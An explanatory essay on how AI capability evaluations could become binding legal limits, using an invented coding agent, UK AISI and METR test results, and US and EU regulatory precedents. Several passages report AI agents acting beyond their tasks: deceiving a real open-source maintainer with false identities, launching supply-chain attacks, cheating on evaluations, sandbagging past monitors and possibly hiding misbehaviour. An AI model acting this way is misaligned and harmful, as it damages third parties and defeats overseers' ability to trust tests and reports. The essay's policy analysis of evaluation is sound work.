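# Binding restrictions on AI agents after capability evaluations

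## How a test result becomes a legal limit

A binding restriction on an AI agent is a limit that a company must obey or face a legal penalty. It may cover who can access the agent, which tools the agent has, what it may do without asking, or how its developer uses it internally before release. The evidence for such a limit would normally come from a capability evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do. A test result has no legal effect unless someone with the power to impose a limit acts on it, and the organisations best known for testing AI systems do not have that power.

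### Agents, autonomy and evaluations

Most people know AI systems as chatbots that answer typed questions. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, define agents in much the same way and add that they work with only limited or intermittent human oversight. An agent consists of a model, which is the trained program that produces its text and choices, and whatever the developer or customer has connected to that model, such as a web browser, passwords or a budget.

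Autonomy is how much an agent may do without a human approving each action. The EU's AI Act, in the definition that Gardhouse and colleagues quote, covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy". For example, one company may let a coding agent read the source code and suggest changes, with a programmer approving each one. Another may let the agent run commands, install software, hold the passwords to the company's servers and work through the night, with a programmer looking at the result in the morning. The model may be the same in both companies, but the agents have different tools and permissions (reading a file is one permission, changing it is another) and need human approval more or less often. Permissions and approval requirements can vary independently. An agent with an administrator's password that must ask before every command may well be safer than an agent with more limited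 access that never asks, at least as long as the human still reads what he is approving.

A test of "the system" is ambiguous. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that, for a possible British testing law, Parliament would have to define whether evaluators test only the underlying model or an agent with tools, credentials, network access and permission to execute commands.

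Gardhouse and colleagues retell a harmless case that shows what an evaluation looks like. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude a small office vending machine to run. Claude had to choose the stock, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. By the end of the month the machine had lost money. Claude had sold metal cubes below cost and given steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and at one point it proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic repeated the experiment months later with better models and a second agent as "CEO". Results improved substantially in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

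Every evaluation has a task, an environment, a set of tools and a measure of success. It also has a finding, which is the evaluator's stated conclusion about the system, for example, that the agent ran the shop at a loss under these conditions. This finding is not a decision about whether Claude may run shops.

Evaluators usually test for dangerous abilities with the system's safeguards reduced or removed, because they want to know the most that the system can do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, did this when it tested agents for hacking ability in July 2026. According to eWEEK, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters meant to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks.

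### From test to limit in six steps

Going from a test to a lasting legal limit takes six steps: test, finding, judgement of risk, decision, enforcement and review. This is a simplification, since real authorities skip or combine steps. An invented case illustrates each step. A company named Harrow has built Mender, a coding agent that fixes software bugs, and wants to sell it to 200,000 programmers.

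An outside evaluator puts Mender on a copy of a small firm's computer network, gives it a junior employee's password, turns off its filters and instructs it to take control of the main server. The evaluator runs this test fifty times. If Harrow objects at this stage, the evaluator has to defend its method, including whether the copied network resembles real ones, whether Mender had enough time and whether another team would get the same result.

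Mender took over the server in 18 of the 50 runs. The evaluator reports that Mender, with its filters off and no human help, succeeds against a network of this type in about 36% of attempts. If the runs are independent, the usual 95% confidence interval is roughly 24% to 50%. Anyone with the log of the runs can check this finding, because it rests on the log and some arithmetic. The log doesn't show whether a customer would ever use Mender this way.

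**Judgement of risk.** A national cyber agency then assesses the finding, using facts the evaluator didn't have: how many customers would attempt an attack, how often the filters would stop them, how well real targets defend themselves, and what attackers can already do with other tools. One analyst might expect 20 serious attempts a month and expect the filters to stop 90% of them, leaving two. At a 36% success rate, that makes 0.72 break-ins a month, or between eight and nine a year. A colleague might accept the finding but think real networks are much harder to break into than the copy. If she puts the success rate at 4%, she gets about one break-in a year. The two analysts disagree about how hard real networks are to attack, and fifty more runs on the same copied network would not settle that.

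**Decision.** After reading both estimates, a regulator could forbid the sale, allow sales only to vetted security firms, take away some of Mender's tools, or do nothing. To impose a restriction, it first needs a statute that allows it to give this order to this company on these grounds. It must then judge how many break-ins a year are acceptable in exchange for a useful product, which no experiment can determine. Suppose it rules that Harrow may sell Mender only if Mender asks a human before connecting to any machine outside the customer's own network. This is a restriction, meaning a limit on a system's release, users, tools, permissions, internal use or further training. It is binding if Harrow faces a fine for ignoring it. If the regulator only recommended this condition, the restriction would be advisory, and Harrow could lawfully refuse. Existing law has several degrees between binding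 and advisory.

**Enforcement.** Six weeks later, inspectors go through Harrow's records and find that, for customers on the most expensive plan, an update lets Mender connect without asking. The 36% no longer matters, because the inspectors now have to prove what Harrow did. Harrow must get a chance to respond, and a court may have to impose the fine.

Harrow can seek review of the order on two grounds. It can argue that the regulator lacked the power to make the order or reasoned badly, which a judge can decide from the documents that existed when the order was made. It can also argue that circumstances have changed, for example because Harrow has built better filters or a rival has since released an agent with the same ability for free. This second argument requires new evidence and quite possibly a new test, and then the whole process starts again.

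Five bodies handled Mender: the evaluator, the cyber agency, the regulator, the inspectors and the court. The steps do not require so many, and a legislature could give the first five steps to a single agency. Even then, justifying one step would not justify another. A regulator can exceed its powers after a flawless test, or act within them while relying on a bad one.

### Three questions that people run together

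AI testing raises three separate questions, which public argument tends to treat as one: what the system can do, how dangerous that is, and who may stop it. The test and the finding help answer the first, and the judgement of risk helps answer the second. The third is about legal power, and unless somebody has that power, there is no decision to enforce or review.

AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in its July 2026 tests, according to eWEEK. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs over four days. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project that volunteers maintain. It researched the maintainers, created false online identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code.

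People can agree on every number in the report and still disagree about how dangerous the agent's behavior was. AISI identified no real-world harm. It had also removed safeguards that ordinary customers would meet, so the ten runs don't directly give a rate for normal use. But the project and the maintainer were real, and the agent had gone outside its task to reach them.

None of this helps with the third question. For that one has to look at what the law allows each evaluator to do.

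### The main evaluators and their powers

A developer's own staff normally test a model first and with the fullest access. They are also the evaluators closest to someone who can stop it, since the company can delay, restrict or withdraw its own model. But the company has this control as the model's owner. The testers advise management, which makes the decision and can later change it unless a law or contract prevents that. Many developers have set out in advance which capabilities call for which safeguards, in policies known as safety frameworks.

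An early version of that idea came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It publishes the results so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. As a private body, METR cannot compel a company to hand over a model or withhold one from release. It accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses significant free access to their models. It also has a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office, which shares enforcement of the AI Act with national authorities, so its methods may well inform a body that has legal powers.

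The American government's evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Its official page now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, presumably because of the directive covered in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). According to that page, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security (especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons), and help industry write voluntary standards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release.

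The list of tasks includes no power to restrict anything, and CAISI "has no authority to restrict models", according to an analysis from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In June 2026, a different agency in the same department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, invoked export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its model Claude Fable 5.

CAISI also has a small budget. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) puts it at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British equivalent's.

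That equivalent, the AI Security Institute, describes itself as a research organisation in the heart of government. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests leading systems both before and after release. In July 2026 the government announced that responsibility for the institute would pass from the technology department to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The move gave the institute no regulatory powers. Its mission on the government's website is still to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The trade association techUK (2024) explained that the institute "is not a regulator" and does not intend its evaluations to certify systems as safe or unsafe. Companies give it access voluntarily.

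Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in a written answer in April 2026 that AISI had tested over 30 models and that its findings lead to "tangible changes" before deployment (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He gave no examples, and a minister has reason to speak well of his own programme, but the claim is plausible because a developer that has invited the testers in will often prefer to fix what they find. AISI has no recourse, however, against a developer that prefers not to. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, criticised the arrangement on this ground in July 2026. The group found that AISI relied on voluntary cooperation and was disconnected from regulatory action, and it called for a regulator that could compel access and set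 conditions for release.

In November 2026 AISI sent the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, a letter giving a judgement of risk that went beyond its findings about particular models. The letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though the institute called itself "highly uncertain". Burnham repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee and called for an international agreement. He issued no order to the companies, but asked them to be transparent and responsible, in the words of 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models.

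## What an evaluation can and cannot establish

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by having it attack two simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, and it did so in three of its ten attempts. It never completed the other range, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control systems.

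AISI drew a firm conclusion from the model's success but almost none from its failure. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access. On Cooling Tower, the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI did not infer that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. This caution soon proved justified, as a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts by May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

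A single genuine success in an evaluation establishes that a system can do a task, at least under the conditions of the test. Establishing that the system can't do it would require showing that it fails with every combination of instructions, tools and time, and evaluators only ever try a few.

### What ten attempts can show

Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, but its true success rate could plausibly be well above or below 30%. The true rate is the share of attempts that would succeed if AISI repeated the test indefinitely, and its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate just under 7% would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely.

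The width of that interval matters more for some questions than for others. Someone asking whether the model endangers badly defended networks can use the lower bound, a 7% success rate. At that rate, an attacker who makes twenty independent attempts on networks like this one has roughly a three in four chance of succeeding at least once.

Ranking models is harder. The later checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of about 26% to 88% for its success rate. Its predecessor finished in 3 of 10, but if the two were equally able, chance alone would split their nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower, which only the later version finished, is probably better evidence of improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stood at 2 of 10 on The Last Ones when The Decoder covered AISI's results and at 3 of 10 in AISI's May post, so one more success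 raised its apparent rate by half.

A model that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 26% (the one-sided 95% limit), which is nearly the rate Mythos Preview showed when it finished three of ten. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)^10, which equals 5% when *p* is about 26%. An evaluator needs 59 failures in a row to lower the limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

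Evaluators can afford 59 runs. On a newer and harder AISI range, the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 59 runs cost about $10,000, though a failing run that uses its whole budget may cost more. Evaluators can also get more information from each run by counting steps. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. Counting only finished runs would miss that progress. AISI has also released a tool, optstop, that adds runs where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are stable.

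However, more runs narrow the estimate only for the setup tested. If something in that setup keeps the model from succeeding, 59 failures reveal little more about the model's capability than ten do.

### Why a capable model can fail a test

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a capability that a model has. Too little of it produces a low score, so evaluators cannot conclude from a low score alone that the model lacks the capability.

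The token budget is the simplest case. A model uses tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes, on every step of a long task, and evaluators cap the number. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap, and AISI expected it to improve further with more tokens. For a separate set of narrower hacking tasks, AISI used a much lower cap of 2.5 million so that it could compare models over time. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt too.

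An agent's score also depends on its tools and on its scaffold, the software that connects the model to those tools and returns the results. AISI used a simple scaffold on those narrower tasks and acknowledged that this also lowered the scores. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the tools, the inference budget (how much computation the model may use), the settings and the form of access as parts of a result's "operational context". If a developer later gives the model better tools, that context changes and the old score may no longer apply.

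*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that a failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness, the software that runs the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a model being given a hacking task that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, so even repeated failures would have shown nothing about the model's hacking ability.

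A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The AI Security Institute considers this a key issue for model evaluations. In a capability test, the main worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. Because the testers asked for this, the result shows that the model can sandbag, but not whether it ever does so unasked. Repeating a test doesn't solve the problem, because a model can hide an ability in every run. Developers can also have their own reasons to want a low score.

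More realistic tests might help. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describes a scaffold that imitates ordinary use of a model. None of the models tested could reliably tell the scaffold's transcripts from real ones. Souly still lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of the study, and a more capable model may be able to tell the difference.

### When a success overstates the ability

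A success proves a capability only if the model did the task. AISI checked its hacking evaluations for cheating, which it defined as breaking the rules or leaving the scope of the task to reach the goal by a shortcut. Every model it examined tried to cheat in some runs. Asking models about it afterwards was unreliable, since they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. To the best of AISI's knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated those results, but it cannot rule this out.

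METR ran into this problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need for it, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had evaluated on its usual agent harness, so the result depended on how it scored those attempts:

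| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range that METR's tasks measure reliably |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is between five and six years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR (2026) warned that none of these numbers is a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

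METR still made a judgement about risk. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That approach is reasonable, but it means the judgement didn't rest mainly on METR's own measurement. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, and that the public should not treat such an evaluation as robust formal oversight.

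Even an honest success may come from conditions easier than the real world. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from its newest range, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that AISI planted no route to compromise in the network, so a model had to find one. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

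GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this range, so the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on its true success rate is 78%. Sampling error is now a minor concern, and the remaining doubts are about the range. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network or responding to intrusions, and the range lacked the cloud services that most companies now use. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, concluded that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. He also thought that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, and he urged organisations to strengthen their defences at once, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

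The research organisation Epoch AI reports a related point that sceptics make about earlier models. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. This is good evidence against expecting a catastrophe to follow directly from a test score. It is weaker evidence that the models lacked the ability, because harm also requires an attacker who gets past the safeguards and then the victim's defences.

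### Capability and propensity

All of these tests measure what a model can do when instructed. A capability score is a poor guide to propensity, which is what a model tends to do unprompted, because a model may be able to do something that it has little tendency to do.

In September 2026 AISI published a test of propensity that recorded how often models in a simulation launched supply-chain attacks on targets outside their task. These attacks tamper with software that other people install. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to spell out what was in scope. The model often asked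 for permission first and got an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

Completing an attack requires both a tendency to try and the skill to finish, so part of the gap between the two newer models may reflect a difference in skill. OpenAI's own tests also seem to rank the two models in the opposite order. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI calls it the better aligned of the two. Both results may well be correct, because a model's rate of misbehaviour varies with the setting. Routine coding work offers few occasions for a supply-chain attack, while AISI had used information from earlier incidents to look for this kind of failure.

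Evaluation awareness weakens evidence about what a model would do more than evidence about what it can do. A model that breaks into a test network it takes for a game has still shown that it can break in, but if it goes beyond its instructions there, it might not do the same on a real network. The AI Security Institute (AISI) names this as the main limitation of its September results, though it thinks it possible that GPT-6 Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation. AISI's July tests give some reason to take that possibility seriously, since agents built on other models targeted real people.

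A clean record is even weaker evidence about a model's propensities than a failed attack is about its capabilities. OpenAI amended its system card six days after publication to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. In its June post, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported misbehaviour of this kind and would presumably catch worse. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. An improving score could therefore reflect either better behaviour or better concealment, and METR doubts that tests before release could distinguish the two without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

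### Whether uncertain tests can carry legal consequences

A company facing a binding order based on such tests could object that it is unfair to attach penalties to evidence of this quality, and that a court should strike the order down. METR could not say whether one model's time horizon was 11 hours or more than 270. AISI's three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Another laboratory using a different scaffold might get a different result, and the law doesn't specify which result is right. El Filali and Bedar note that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations that follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" without defining them, and that NIST's guidance calls for documented tests and metrics without setting how much testing is enough. Carro and colleagues warn that governments may end up relying on incomplete,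 misleading or selectively reported results.

The usual reply is that uncertainty alone shouldn't disqualify a test, because drug and aircraft regulators also have to act on uncertain tests. Suppose that none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers liver failure. By the same arithmetic as for the ten failed runs, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases among a million users. A regulator may approve the drug anyway and withdraw it later if the cases appear. Aviation authorities certify an airliner after test flights that cover a tiny part of the conditions it will meet in decades of service.

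That reply answers the complaint in its general form, but the comparison makes AI testing look more reliable than it is. Pharmacies sell the same pill that was tested in the trial, whereas Mythos Preview changed between April and May, and a customer can change an agent's tools in an afternoon. An agent may also behave differently when it is being tested, while a patient's liver works the same way inside a trial as outside it. El Filali and Bedar write that an aircraft earns trust by flying repeatedly, within tolerances and in all sorts of weather, but AISI's evidence on The Last Ones came from ten runs on one network. Finally, a drug stays off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective, whereas an AI agent would stay on the market despite doubts about it if a government had to prove its case before restricting it.

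So the complaint succeeds against orders that need an upper limit on what a model can do, but not against those that need only a lower limit. Restricting a model because it can take over weakly defended networks requires only a lower limit, which the tests supply. Permission to release a model because it can't do so depends on an upper limit, and too small a budget, a poor scaffold or sandbagging can make the model look less capable than it is. The regulator must still judge what a success on a test network means for real ones. Haigh made that judgment too, but he was giving advice, and an order would have to survive a challenge.

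Whether an evaluation can show that a law applies to a model also depends on the law's wording. A court could not use METR's figures to decide whether a law restricting models with a time horizon above 100 hours applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, because some of the figures are above 100 hours and others are below. A law restricting models that had taken over a specified test network without human help would have covered Mythos Preview after its first complete run, provided someone had read the transcript and ruled out cheating.

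## How existing law separates expert assessment from the power to decide

Governments have long turned uncertain expert findings into enforceable decisions about medicines, air pollution, aircraft, and elderly people who can no longer manage their money. In most of these fields, one body assesses and another decides, and the laws differ mainly in how hard they make it for the deciding body to disagree with the experts. Some officials may ignore their experts without giving a reason, while others must accept the experts' findings. In a few fields, the expert's signature is effectively the decision.

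| Arrangement | Example | What the decision-maker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Pure advice | US drug advisory committees | Nothing |
| Duty to answer | US accident investigators' recommendations | Reply within 90 days, with reasons for any refusal |
| Duty to explain | US clean air committee, EU animal feed committee | Justify a departure in terms that a court can review |
| Required opinion | EU medicines | Wait for the opinion, then decide and explain any departure |
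| Partly binding finding | US control of addictive drugs | Accept the scientific findings and decide the rest |
| Delegated certification | US aircraft, EU medical devices | Often very little, unless something goes wrong |

### Advice that an agency may ignore

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, can consult an advisory committee of outside doctors and scientists, along with some members who represent patients and industry. The committee meets in public and usually votes, for example on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Under FDA regulations, the Commissioner alone decides what action to take. The agency also largely decides when to consult a committee.

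*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared the votes at 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 with the FDA's later decisions. The agency departed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases, and three quarters of those departures were stricter than the advice. It departed more often when the committee was divided and when the question concerned a product's safety, although only 27 of the meetings dealt with safety actions, according to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*. The study found no association between the FDA's departures and media coverage or the advisers' conflicts of interest.

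A later study seems to show the opposite. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 298 votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA's actions matched 88% of them. By November 2022 the agency had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that won a positive vote, but also 20 of the 60 that got a negative one, so most of its departures from the votes looked lenient. Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from how long after the votes each team tracked the FDA's decisions. One year after the vote, the FDA had followed 85% of the positive votes on new drugs and 88% of the negative ones. Drugs approved after a negative vote took a median of 700 days to win approval, compared with 74 days after a positive vote. New evidence may have justified some of the approvals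 that followed negative votes, but the FDA usually didn't ask the committee to look at it.

High agreement doesn't show that the advice had much influence. Daval and colleagues note that the committee may persuade the agency or predict what it would have done anyway, or the agency may organise the meeting to get the answer it wants. Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher, wrote in a commentary that the agency "appears to have been looking for reasons to approve drugs", as RAPS's *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations* reports. The FDA has also been consulting committees less often. It held 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, and the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

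Ignoring a committee's advice can still hurt an agency. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab (Aduhelm), an Alzheimer's drug, after its advisory committee voted almost unanimously against it. Three advisers resigned, and the agency faced months of public criticism. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, suggests that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before controversial reversals.

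The British and American AI testing bodies are in a weaker position than an FDA committee, because their advice usually goes to the developer rather than to an agency that can forbid a sale.

### A duty to answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and recommends changes, but it can't order an airline or a railway to make them. Section 1135 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the aviation regulator, to respond formally in writing to each recommendation within 90 days. The Secretary must adopt the recommendation in full, adopt part of it or refuse it, and must give a proposed timetable for anything adopted and detailed reasons for anything refused.

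The Board must publish both the recommendation and the answer, and since 2024 the law has required a free online database for this. For recommendations about airlines, the Secretary also reports to Congress every year. The report lists what he has refused in the past year and what he has accepted but not finished, and explains any deadline that he has missed. (The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act can likewise send alerts to a body with enforcement powers.)

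Recipients have adopted more than four in five of the Board's recommendations, by its own count. That is a good record for a body without power over them, though the count includes companies and state governments as well as the department, and adoption can take decades. After two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the Board began recommending automatic systems that stop a train when its driver misses a signal. Railways objected to the cost for decades. Congress finally required the systems in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. The duty to answer leaves the department free to refuse a recommendation, but it creates a record of the refusal and the reasons for it, which Congress can consult after a later accident.

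### A duty to explain a departure

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on common air pollutants and reviews them every five years. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), which Congress created in 1977, assesses the science and recommends changes. The D.C. Circuit (2002), the federal appeals court that hears challenges to these limits, noted that by law the committee's seven members include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and a representative of state pollution agencies. Section 7607(d) of *Title 42* of the U.S. Code requires the EPA to summarise the committee's advice when it proposes a limit, and to explain any important difference between its proposal and that advice. The explanation becomes part of the record that a court examines if someone sues.

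People do sue when an agency departs from its experts' advice, as happened with the EPA's limit for ozone. In 2006 a panel of 23 scientists from the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) unanimously advised the EPA to lower the limit from 0.08 parts per million to between 0.060 and 0.070. The EPA chose 0.075. The dispute was about what happens to people at low concentrations, where the evidence was thin. In one set of laboratory studies, the physiologist William Adams had exposed thirty volunteers to ozone at several concentrations, including 0.08 and 0.06 but none in between. At 0.06, no more than six of them lost 10% or more of their lung function. One CASAC adviser called the number of data points "pitiful". The EPA accepted that the older limit was too high, but argued that going below 0.075 would help much only if harm continued at concentrations well below those in the key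 studies, which it was not prepared to assume.

In *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit upheld the limit of 0.075. It held that the EPA must give a sound scientific reason for rejecting a scientific conclusion of its advisory committee, CASAC, and cannot simply recite the word "uncertainty". If the EPA accepts the science but differs on how much protection is needed, a rational explanation of that policy choice is enough. CASAC had recommended a maximum of 0.070 without making clear whether this was a scientific conclusion that people would suffer harm at that level or only a policy judgment that a lower number left a better margin of safety. If CASAC had found that harm was likely at 0.070, the EPA's general appeal to uncertainty would have been unacceptable.

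Under a similar law, an AI evaluator would have good reason to write its findings carefully. If the team that tested Mender, the invented coding agent, had only advised against selling it, a regulator could have responded with its own policy judgement. If the team had reported that Mender took over the server in 18 of 50 runs and stated a scientific conclusion about how far that result applies to real networks, the regulator would have had to respond on those same points.

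The EPA disagreed with its advisers on more than ozone. *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science* (McCarthy, 2007) described CASAC as sharply critical of several of the agency's decisions. The duty to explain has some force. In a 2009 case about fine particles, the D.C. Circuit found that the EPA had not adequately explained why it rejected the committee's advice.

A European court reached much the same rule in a case where the government was stricter than its scientists. Farmers used to feed virginiamycin, an antibiotic, to healthy animals to make them grow faster. Denmark banned the practice in 1998 because it feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, making related antibiotics useless in hospitals. The EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark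 and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, withdrew the authorisation across the EU anyway in December 1998. Pfizer, the world's only producer, challenged the withdrawal in court.

Pfizer lost in September 2002, according to a court notice reprinted by Times Higher Education (2002). *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) explains the court's reasoning. The committee's role was to advise, so the Council could depart from its opinion, but only by giving specific reasons of a scientific level "at least commensurate" with that opinion. The Council met this standard by relying on material in the committee's opinion and on other studies. It did not have to prove that resistance would reach patients, but it could not act on mere conjecture. The Council had described the ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after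 further research.

The government won both cases, which raises doubts about how demanding the duty is. *On Crosswords and Jigsaw Puzzles*, an article about EU judges and specialist boards of appeal, examines how likely judges are to form an independent and reliable opinion of an agency's technical reasoning. If they can't, an agency with skilful lawyers may satisfy the duty without being right. Even then, the agency must give reasons that its own scientists are willing to defend, and the file also contains the adviser's contrary view.

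### An opinion that must come first

The FDA can approve a drug without consulting an advisory committee, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, cannot authorise a medicine through the central EU procedure without an opinion from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The EMA's committee for human medicines has 210 days to assess an application, not counting the time the company spends answering questions. The Commission then drafts a decision, on which the member states have a say, and normally issues the final version within 67 days. Under Regulation 726/2004, the Commission must attach a detailed explanation if its draft departs from the committee's opinion. It almost never departs from the opinion, but it sometimes hesitates to follow it. In January 2025, it asked the committee to consider new safety information about lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug that the committee had endorsed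 two months earlier. The committee confirmed its opinion in February, and the Commission authorised the drug in April.

The committee does nearly all the scientific work here, but the Commission is legally responsible for the result. When the Commission refused to authorise the antipsychotic Fanaptum, the manufacturer sued it. The issues in *Vanda Pharmaceuticals v Commission* (2019) included the Commission's duty to give reasons and the scientific evaluation of the drug's risks and benefits, so the Commission had to defend an assessment it had not carried out.

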